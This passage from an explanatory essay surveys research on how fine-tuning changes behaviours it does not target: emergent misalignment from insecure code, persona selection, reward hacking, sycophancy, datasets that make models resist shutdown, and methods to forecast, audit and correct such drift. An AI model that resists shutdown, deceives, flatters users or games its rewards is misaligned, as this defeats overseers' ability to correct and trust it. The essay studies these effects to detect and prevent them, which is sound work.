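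Nief and colleagues argue that the whole effect is an artefact of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that freezes the model's weights and trains a small addition to them. The rank of the addition limits how complicated a change it can make. As they raised the rank, the transfer first grew and then shrank, and it vanished when they trained all the weights. The transfer also depended on context. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers did so in only 12.9% without the system prompt used in training. Plausibly, a small addition has to reproduce the digits through a broad internal change, while a larger one can fit them directly. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer of preferences under full fine-tuning. But Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains its models,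 so it is hard to judge how far the limitation applies to commercial models.

### Insecure code and old bird names

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a language model on insecure code can make it behave badly on questions unrelated to code, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. Misaligned answers can be rare. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), three models fine-tuned on insecure code with different seeds gave misaligned answers 2.25%, 4.25% and 5.25% of the time after 375 training steps, while the original model gave none. The uncertainty intervals are wide, and each includes zero. But the average alignment score fell from 94.3 to between 85.5 and 86.8, a drop several times larger than the differences between seeds, so chance is a poor explanation for it.

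When fine-tuning on insecure code makes a model less safe, the security flaws may not always be the cause. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on insecure code, its rate of unsafe replies rose from 40.75% to 45.4%, but secure code raised it to 47.85%. They used attack prompts, so their test may have measured a general weakening of refusals instead of the malice usually meant by emergent misalignment. Still, the result shows why an experiment on insecure code needs a comparison with secure code.

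Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on outdated names for birds, and, as Ye and colleagues summarise the result, it took on a nineteenth-century persona. Betley and colleagues call effects like this *weird generalization*. The bird names are harmless, and the link between them and the model's other new behaviour seems to be the kind of person who would write them.

That is the idea behind the *persona selection model*, which Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah set out on Anthropic's alignment blog in 2026. To predict its pretraining text, a model has to learn to imitate many kinds of writer. Later training then makes some of these characters more likely than others, and the chosen character brings its other habits with it. Bayes' rule gives a simple version:

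P(character | examples) ∝ P(character) × P(examples | character)

Suppose that before fine-tuning, the odds that a model writes as a nineteenth-century naturalist rather than a modern assistant are 1 to 10,000, and that the naturalist is ten times as likely as the assistant to use each old name. After six such names, the odds are 100 to 1 in the naturalist's favour. If someone then asks the model what year it is, it is more likely to answer as the naturalist would.

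But a modern writer fond of old bird names would fit the examples just as well. If this writer and the naturalist give every example the same probability, no number of examples changes the odds between them. The year in the model's answer is then a free behaviour, and pretraining determines it. Old books contain many naturalists, and modern writers rarely use old names consistently, so the naturalist starts out much more probable.

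For insecure code, the corresponding choice is between a programmer who is malicious in general and one who writes bad code but is otherwise decent. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises research on why training might favour the generally malicious one. On one account, different misaligned models converge on a shared internal direction because general misalignment is a more stable solution, with a lower loss, than misalignment confined to one task. Another group traced the relevant persona features to pretraining documents. These findings connect the character explanation to the one based on shared representations, since a character may itself be a direction in the activations. However, a character's habits should make sense together, while a steering vector learned from numbers can combine effects that are not connected in any human text.

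### How much depends on similarity to the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, think the shared-direction and persona accounts are both overstated. They fine-tuned models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, then had another language model score the harmfulness of their answers to 822 prompts. Before training, they measured how far the original model's activations on each of these prompts were from its average activations on the training prompts.

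The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more harmful the answer tended to be. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the original models. Li and colleagues calculated these figures from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, using the best layer in each model, so the relationship for single prompts is probably weaker. The correlation did hold across many layers.

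The form of the examples mattered as well as their content. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad advice as code, or insecure code as advice, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. They also compared the internal directions learned from different datasets. The directions from bad medical and financial advice were very similar (cosine 0.77), but those from bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). One model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered this to 1.30%, while removing the direction learned from insecure code raised it to 15.28%. These results are strong evidence against a single misalignment direction common to all such training.

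The evidence against personas is weaker. Li and colleagues gave four models an evil system prompt before any fine-tuning and found that the harmfulness of their answers was barely correlated with distance from the training data (−0.08 on average). After the same models were fine-tuned on insecure code, the average correlation was −0.75. But the correlations for the individual prompted models ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, and for Olmo, the evil prompt and the fine-tuning gave almost the same correlation, about −0.65.

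A character also needn't appear equally often in every conversation. In the Bayesian version, the prompt is further evidence about who is writing, so a question that resembles the training data should bring out the new character more strongly. Li and colleagues' results do count against a permanent switch to an evil persona. They also found that adding a few random tokens to the end of a question could change the average harmfulness of a model's answers by more than 50 points out of 100, which is hard to reconcile with a settled character.

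### Training on good behaviour

Training can also improve behaviours it doesn't target. In the OpenAI study *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) mixed a small share of specially written conversations into ordinary reinforcement learning. In these conversations, they rewarded traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare when pressure from a user or a competing incentive made those traits difficult to show. They also trained a comparison model from the same starting point with the same amount of computation.

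The model trained on these traits did better on 44 of 53 other tests, including tests of deception, sycophancy and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). Many of these are close to the trained traits, so two further runs give stronger evidence. When Jagadeesh and colleagues left out all conversations about health and science, the model still improved on tests that scored medical conversations against criteria written by doctors. When they used only conversations about health, it improved on tests of deception and reward hacking in other areas. A lucky random seed could raise many related scores at once, but this is less likely to happen with three different training mixtures.

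Even the health-only run trained the model directly on traits such as honesty. The improvement therefore spread from one topic to others, which is a smaller generalisation than from insecure code to malice. Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may entrench beneficial personas. A simpler possibility is that the model learned a few widely useful habits, such as admitting uncertainty. The study wasn't designed to distinguish between these explanations.

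The trained model was also harder to push into harmful behaviour with hostile persona prompts, but responded to helpful ones as readily as the comparison model did. It also resisted later fine-tuning on bad medical advice, especially in areas other than health. But the comparison model in the fine-tuning experiment had received no reinforcement learning of any kind, so Jagadeesh and colleagues don't know how much of the resistance came from the beneficial traits.

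### Where the explanations disagree

The table sets out what each explanation predicts if engineers repeat the same fine-tuning.

| Explanation | Free behaviours that move | With a new seed | With a different base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Any that the training leaves loose | Size and direction vary | Size and direction vary |
| Shared representations | Those that use the same internal directions, whether or not they are related in meaning | Similar change | Possibly a different change |
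| Character | Those typical of the same kind of writer, even on distant topics | Similar change | Similar change, if the pretraining text was similar |

The last column separates the number lists from the bird names. A preference usually passes through number lists only when the student model is identical to the teacher, whereas any model trained on enough old books could imitate a Victorian naturalist. Ye and colleagues built thousands of datasets with surprising side effects, using tests on one small model. Many of these datasets had the same effects on models of other families and sizes, which quirks of one model's internals can't easily explain.

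The explanations also differ in how far they depart from the maximum entropy picture. In the running example, the tilt that matches only length raises agreement with false claims from 18% to 24%. Chance requires the smallest departure, because the rate might be 20% in one run and 28% in another, but the average could still be 24%. Shared representations can take the model further from the tilt, because they can also change its replies to prompts outside the training data.

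The prediction can fail even on the training prompts if training changes which character the model imitates. Suppose the starting model imitates one of two writers in each reply, a flatterer 20% of the time and a teacher 80% of the time. The flatterer writes long replies 80% of the time and agrees with 66% of false claims. The teacher writes long replies 30% of the time and agrees with 6% of false claims. Neither writer's agreement depends on length. This mixture exactly reproduces the starting model's rates for all four kinds of reply.

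If training changes only how often the model imitates each writer, it has to imitate the flatterer 80% of the time to reach 70% long replies:

0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70%

Agreement then rises to 0.8 × 66% + 0.2 × 6% = 54%, instead of 24%. The regression slope that predicts drift is now 1.2, because it is measured between the two writers, whereas the slope across individual replies was 0.2. The resulting policy's KL divergence from the starting model is 0.41, more than twice the 0.18 required to match the length.

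Other pairs of writers could produce the same starting model, so engineers can't tell from its replies alone how far agreement would rise. After training, though, they could tell the two processes apart by looking only at long replies, which would still agree with 30% of false claims under the tilt but with 61% under the change of character.

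## How can drift on unlisted behaviours be predicted, found and corrected?

A side effect is easiest to correct before training, when editing the data may be enough. At that stage engineers have only the data and the starting model to examine, and the simplest check is to read the data.

### Can people see it coming?

Ye and colleagues asked machine learning researchers to predict how training on each of 64 datasets, taken from their collection of 6,575, would change a small model's behaviour. Each dataset has about 150 questions and answers and makes the model more likely to show at least one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown, acting distressed or writing as if in the nineteenth century. Many of the datasets look like ordinary training data. The researchers read some examples from a dataset and picked one of the eight behaviours. They were right in 63% of trials. Random guessing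 would have been right in 50%, because most of the datasets cause several of the behaviours and any of these counted as correct. A frontier language model was right in 86%.

The model scored well partly because one answer was so often correct. About 67% of the 64 datasets make models resist shutdown more, so anyone who always predicted this would have beaten the researchers. But the model was also much better at naming the particular behaviour each dataset was built to cause. It was right 57% of the time, compared with 21% for the researchers and 12.5% for guessing.

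The effects of ordinary data may be easier to predict than those of these datasets, which came from a search that favoured effects language models failed to predict. But the test was easier than a developer's task in another way, because the researchers could choose from a list of eight behaviours and a developer has no such list. When a language model made four guesses without a list, none of them matched for 19% of the collection.

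A developer could instead try the training on a small model first. Ye and colleagues found all of their effects on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and 72% of the datasets had the same effect on all five other models they tried, the largest with 14 billion. That fell to 53% among the datasets that every model had got wrong in a multiple-choice test, so a small-model trial is less reliable for the datasets where it would be most useful. The study also can't show how often a large model changes in a way that a small one doesn't, because it includes only effects that appeared in the small one.

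### Forecasts from the model's activations

Wang and colleagues, whose fine-tuned model came to name Ronald Reagan in nearly all its answers about favourite leaders, also tried to forecast such changes without training. They ran the starting model over the training data and averaged its activations at the end of each example. They then added a multiple of this average, h̄, to the model's activations while it answered a test question:

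new activations = old activations + α·h̄

If the data contain a hidden bias towards pandas, the altered model should name pandas more often. The forecast takes about a fifth of the computing time that fine-tuning does. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite.

| Favourite | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
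| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecast gets the direction right in three of four cases but predicts size poorly. On the larger Qwen2.5-32B, it gave 23.2% for pandas, while training produced 63.4%. Even these results overstate the method's accuracy, because Wang and colleagues tried values of α from 0 to 8 and reported the best one. A developer who hasn't yet trained the model can't know which value is best, and the choice can change the forecast greatly. In one test on Reagan, it was 21.4% at α = 2 and 3.2% at α = 3, where the model's output started to break down. Still, GPT-4o found no sign of any of these preferences when it read the same data, so the activations contain evidence that a reader doesn't see in the text.

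*Persona vectors*, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, use a model's activations to measure a chosen trait, such as flattery. Engineers collect replies that show the trait and neutral replies for comparison. The vector v is the average activation over the first group minus the average over the second. The product v·h then scores how strongly any other reply, with activations h, shows the trait. Engineers can score training data before using it, or the model's replies after training. If the preferred replies in a set of comparisons score higher for flattery than the rejected ones, engineers should expect training to increase flattery. This method can only find drift in traits that someone has thought to measure.

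### What a preference dataset rewards

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, did not need to name the behaviours in advance. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that represents a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features correspond to a recognisable concept. Bhalla and colleagues grouped related features and measured how much more active each group was in preferred replies than in rejected ones. A language model then labelled the groups.

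They tested this by training Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on Dolci, a public preference dataset. Differences in the data accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much the groups changed (R² = 0.9). This supports the covariance rule for exponential tilts, under which a behaviour grows more the more strongly it is associated with reward. Forecasts for particular kinds of prompt were less accurate (R² = 0.58), partly because a single kind often made up only about 0.1% of the data. Both tests used prompts from Dolci, so they don't show whether the method can forecast a habit that spreads to other conversations, as the goblins did.

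The method also found faults that nobody had planted. Some of Dolci's comparisons rewarded complying with unsafe requests, and the trained model did worse than its starting model on standard jailbreak resistance tests. Other comparisons rewarded flattering answers to speculative questions about physics. Training on Dolci also made the model add more invented links to replies on sensitive subjects.

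A behaviour may be more common in preferred replies only because it tends to occur alongside something else that the reward favours. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by editing the replies. A language model proposes a behaviour that a reward model seems to favour. A second step adds that behaviour to the lower-scoring reply and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The explanation passes only if the first score rises and the second falls. Even with the best explainer, only 48% of explanations passed both checks. This kind of edit could have shown whether OpenAI's Nerdy reward favoured the word "goblin" or a playful style.

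*From Weights to Words* (2026) attaches a plain-language label to each direction in a preference model, so people can read and edit what the model has inferred from their choices. Its two experiments, with about 900 people in total, used such labels to improve preference learning on moral dilemmas and films.

### A blind comparison after training

Engineers can compare a trained model's replies with those of the starting model. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) automated this comparison in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, without specifying in advance which differences to look for.

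The audit first sorts a large bank of prompts into groups on similar subjects. Both models answer every prompt under the same sampling settings. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of replies and describes in a sentence or two how the models differ. A second language model then reads this description and a single reply to a prompt that wasn't used to write the description. It isn't told which model wrote the reply, and it scores from 0 to 100 how well the reply fits the description of one model rather than the other.

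If the description is useful, one model's replies should tend to get higher scores. Pope and colleagues measure this with the *AUC*, the probability that a random reply from the first model scores higher than a random reply from the second. An AUC of 0.5 means the description doesn't help tell the two models apart, and 1 means it always separates them. A rank test gives each description a p-value.

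With 135 groups of prompts, about seven useless descriptions would pass a 5% test by chance. The audit therefore uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and accepts the descriptions with the first k p-values. This keeps the expected share of useless descriptions among those accepted to about 5%.

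Pope and colleagues tested the audit by instructing one copy of a Gemini model to adopt a persona, such as a particular attitude or interest, and comparing it with an uninstructed copy. They ran this comparison four times for each of 36 personas. In every run, at least one group of prompts about some other subject led to a description that matched the persona. On average, 65% of the groups did. The accepted descriptions had an average AUC of 0.94.

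These recovery rates probably overstate how well the audit would find ordinary drift. Pope and colleagues chose personas that show up clearly in open-ended text, and an explicit instruction affects nearly every reply. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports a related problem with tests that look for planted behaviours in a model's internals. One behaviour became consistently harder to read there when its training data was generated in a different way.

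The results on real changes are therefore more informative. One Llama model had been trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, another had ten facts altered directly in its weights, and a third had undergone training meant to make it forget Harry Potter. The table shows how many descriptions passed, averaged over three runs.

| Change to the model | Persona prompts (135 tested) | Prompts about people and groups (50 tested) | Common misconceptions (15 tested) |
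|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Ten edited facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The reasoning model stayed on topic better. It also rejected harm and deception more consistently, which the training hadn't targeted. The model with ten edited facts often drifted into talking about Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, probably because one of the edits concerned Tirana. It was also more likely to justify harm. A conventional test of its yes-or-no answers showed almost no change. The model made to forget Harry Potter left factual answers blank or got them wrong slightly more often.

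An accepted description may contain wrong clauses, because it usually combines several differences and the blind test validates only the whole. It also isn't a causal explanation. The audit can tell a side effect from a chance result of one training run only if engineers repeat the audit on a run with another seed. At about $0.09 per description, the 200 descriptions for one changed model would cost roughly $18.

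Small drifts are harder to find. In the running example, matching length raises agreement with false claims from 18% to 24%. A description that identified agreement perfectly would have an AUC of only 0.5 + (0.24 − 0.18)/2 = 0.53, whereas the weakest descriptions that passed in Pope and colleagues' tests had AUCs of about 0.57 to 0.62. The first language model might not even produce that description for the second stage to test. In 20 pairs of replies, about four from the starting model and five from the tuned one would agree with a false claim, while eight from the starting model and fourteen from the tuned one would be long. The first language model would therefore report the change in length, which the engineers already know about.

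### Asking the model

Engineers can also train a model to report on its own behaviour. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as "Hint: A", and trained it to predict how its answer would change without the hint. They made the training labels by running the original model with and without the hint.

Training on these predictions also changes how the model responds to hints, so the labels gradually go out of date. A KL penalty on the model's ordinary answers limited this drift but didn't eliminate it. On questions where the original and trained models behaved differently, the trained model's reports matched its own behaviour 79% of the time, even though all its training labels described the original. The figure was 82% for moral judgements about users' stories and 63% for refusals. Without the penalty, the reports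 fitted the original model better.

The reports also tracked changes caused by other training. When Guo and colleagues mixed warm, empathetic dialogue into the training, which makes models more sycophantic, the reports matched the model's new responses to hints better than its old ones, even though no label described the change. Developers could therefore get some warning of drift by adding a fixed set of such questions to their usual training.

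But a large drift might make the reports unreliable. In one experiment, Guo and colleagues controlled how often the labels agreed with the model's current behaviour. The effect appeared when they agreed at least 70% of the time and collapsed at 60%. That threshold isn't universal. Labels from a Llama model matched the original Qwen model's on only 53% of examples and still worked, though the accuracy of the reports fell from 88% to 69%.

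Each model in these experiments learned to report on one kind of cue, so a model that can report how a hint affects it won't report unprompted that it has started mentioning goblins.

### What these checks still miss

The results of any test of a model's replies depend on the prompts. If Pope and colleagues had used only persona prompts, they would have concluded that making the model forget Harry Potter had no side effects. Their prompts were also single questions, so their audit can't detect a change that appears only after a long conversation.

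Rare behaviours need large samples even when the prompts are right. If a behaviour occurs with probability p in each reply, and replies are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n replies is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which is close to 3/p when p is small. The table shows the result for a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 replies.

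| Replies sampled | Chance of seeing it at least once |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 6,932 | 50% |
| 29,956 | 95% |
| 46,050 | 99% |

Showing that training has made the behaviour more common takes even more replies. Engineers need about 185,000 from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from one to two in 10,000, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. In a billion replies, a behaviour with a one-in-10,000 rate would occur about 100,000 times.

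To learn more from a small test, Jones and colleagues estimate the probability that each query produces the behaviour, rather than recording whether it does so once. This probability can be tiny without being zero. If Q(n) is the probability that only one query in n exceeds, then in their data −ln Q(n) shrinks by a roughly constant factor each time n grows tenfold. A straight line fitted to the ten riskiest queries on log-log axes can therefore be extended to much larger values of n.

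Suppose Q(100) is 0.0045% and Q(1,000) is 0.034%. Then −ln Q falls from 10 to 8, a factor of 0.8. Two more tenfold increases in queries bring it to 5.1, so the riskiest of 100,000 queries would produce the behaviour about 0.6% of the time. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that test queries resemble real ones, and it works only for behaviours that engineers have named. It would also miss a behaviour that only an unusual trigger sets off, if no test query came near that trigger.

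The last source of error is the judge. A language model that shares a misconception with the model under test won't mark agreement with it as an error, and a judge can't detect dialect prejudice without seeing the same content in two dialects. Rare behaviour is a problem even for a good judge. If the behaviour occurs in one of every 10,000 replies and the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, a sample of 30,000 will contain about three real cases and 300 false alarms, and people will have to read every flagged reply to find the real cases.

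### Changing the target, the data or the reward

Once engineers find a behaviour that has drifted, they can add it to the list of matched statistics. In the running example, they would require the model to write long replies 70% of the time and to agree with 5% of false claims. The exponential tilt that meets both targets has multipliers of about 1.46 on long replies and −1.84 on agreeing ones. Its divergence from the starting model is 0.32, compared with 0.18 when only length is matched. This corrects the overall agreement rate but leaves the rate at each length unconstrained. The model agrees in 6.4% of its long replies and 1.7% of its short ones, while the demonstrator agrees in 5% of both.

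Subtracting a penalty from the reward has the same mathematical form as setting a target rate, except that engineers choose the size of the penalty instead. The minimal correction for sycophancy subtracts a penalty just large enough to prevent sycophancy from increasing. Bhalla and colleagues compared penalties of this kind with three other methods. The first filters the training data. The second, *inoculation prompting*, adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour during training and removes the instruction afterwards, so that the model learns the behaviour as a response to the instruction. The third, *activation steering*, adds the behaviour's direction to the model's activations during training, which reduces the pressure on the model to learn it.

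Researchers first altered 5% of a model's training data to teach it five habits, one of which was bringing up goblins. All four methods they tested reduced the habits. Filtering individual tokens worked less well on diffuse traits such as overconfidence, which can't be identified from any particular word.

Results on real data were more mixed. When Bhalla and colleagues targeted one formatting habit, such as bold text, other habits such as emoji and tables usually declined too. Methods based on the sparse autoencoder's features were more precise but removed less. Penalties worked best for restoring refusals of harmful requests, across models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, while inoculation prompting gave no consistent benefit. Steering the preferred replies weakened the direction it was meant to strengthen, perhaps because training compensated for the steering.

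Correctly predicting a behaviour doesn't guarantee that it can be fixed, and the rare behaviours that the data analysis had uncovered were the hardest to fix. Bhalla and colleagues tried to suppress four of them, but only the invented links fell by a statistically reliable amount. A stronger penalty on sycophancy in general brought it back roughly to its starting level but no lower, and a very strong penalty reduced the model's accuracy on other tasks.

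Filtering can also fail because the behaviour has another source. After Bhalla and colleagues filtered out comparisons that rewarded questionable fan fiction, DPO still made the model write somewhat more of it. They found many more examples of it in the data from the earlier fine-tuning stage. Filtering also removes whatever else the examples taught. Anthropic dropped the business training that had made Opus 4.7 less honest, and the next model fell for more scams.

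A reward term can be easier to remove cleanly if it is separate from the others. OpenAI could delete the Nerdy reward, although GPT-5.5 had already learned about goblins from its training examples. An ordinary reward model mixes preferences together. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes one whose score is a weighted sum of readable features, so engineers can change one weight without affecting replies where that feature is inactive. Changing the weights of some safety features shifted the scores of the targeted replies and barely changed the rest. In a different approach, He and colleagues retrain the reward model on new comparisons in which they add the superficial feature to the worse reply, because the original data lacked such informative pairs. They report less reward hacking with little loss of general ability.

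### Can adding constraints ever finish?

Suppose engineers repeat the cycle: they find a statistic on which the policy differs from the demonstrator, add it to the list, retrain, and search again. In theory the cycle ends. Write c for the demonstrator, p_old for the current policy and p_new for the policy after one more statistic. The Pythagorean identity for exponential tilts gives

D(c‖p_old) = D(c‖p_new) + D(p_new‖p_old)

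Suppose the new statistic is a rate, and that the policy missed it by δ. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, closing that gap requires a divergence of at least 2δ². So every round brings the policy closer to the demonstrator by at least 2δ², and the number of rounds before no gap of δ remains is at most

D(c‖π₀) / 2δ²

where π₀ is the starting model. In the running example, the divergence starts at 0.33, so engineers need at most 16 rounds to remove every gap of ten percentage points. They actually need far fewer, because there are only four kinds of reply. The attraction of the bound is that it doesn't depend on how many replies are possible. If the divergence for full-length replies were 100, the limit would be 5,000 rounds for gaps of ten points and 500,000 for gaps of one point.

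The argument assumes that training hits every target exactly and keeps all the earlier ones, which real training doesn't do. A fix for one habit shifts others, as with bold text and emoji, so some rounds may undo earlier progress. The argument also assumes that the search finds any gap larger than δ, but the audits above could miss one.

Each statistic added to the training targets needs a reliable detector and enough demonstrator replies to estimate its rate. If engineers compare a policy with a fixed set of demonstrator replies on 1,000 statistics, about 50 will differ by chance at the usual 5% level even if all the true rates match, and training the policy to remove those differences would fit it to noise. Each statistic used in training also can no longer serve as an independent check.

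Correcting something that the policy does once in 10,000 replies and the demonstrator never does reduces the divergence between them by only about 0.0001, and there may be thousands of such behaviours. An engineer who corrected them in order of how much each adds to the divergence would reach the dangerous ones last. Ordering them by harm makes more sense, with prompts written to provoke the worst, even though many harmless habits will stay unmatched. The list also has to be rechecked for each new model, because a different starting model and different training data can change behaviours that needed no constraint last time.
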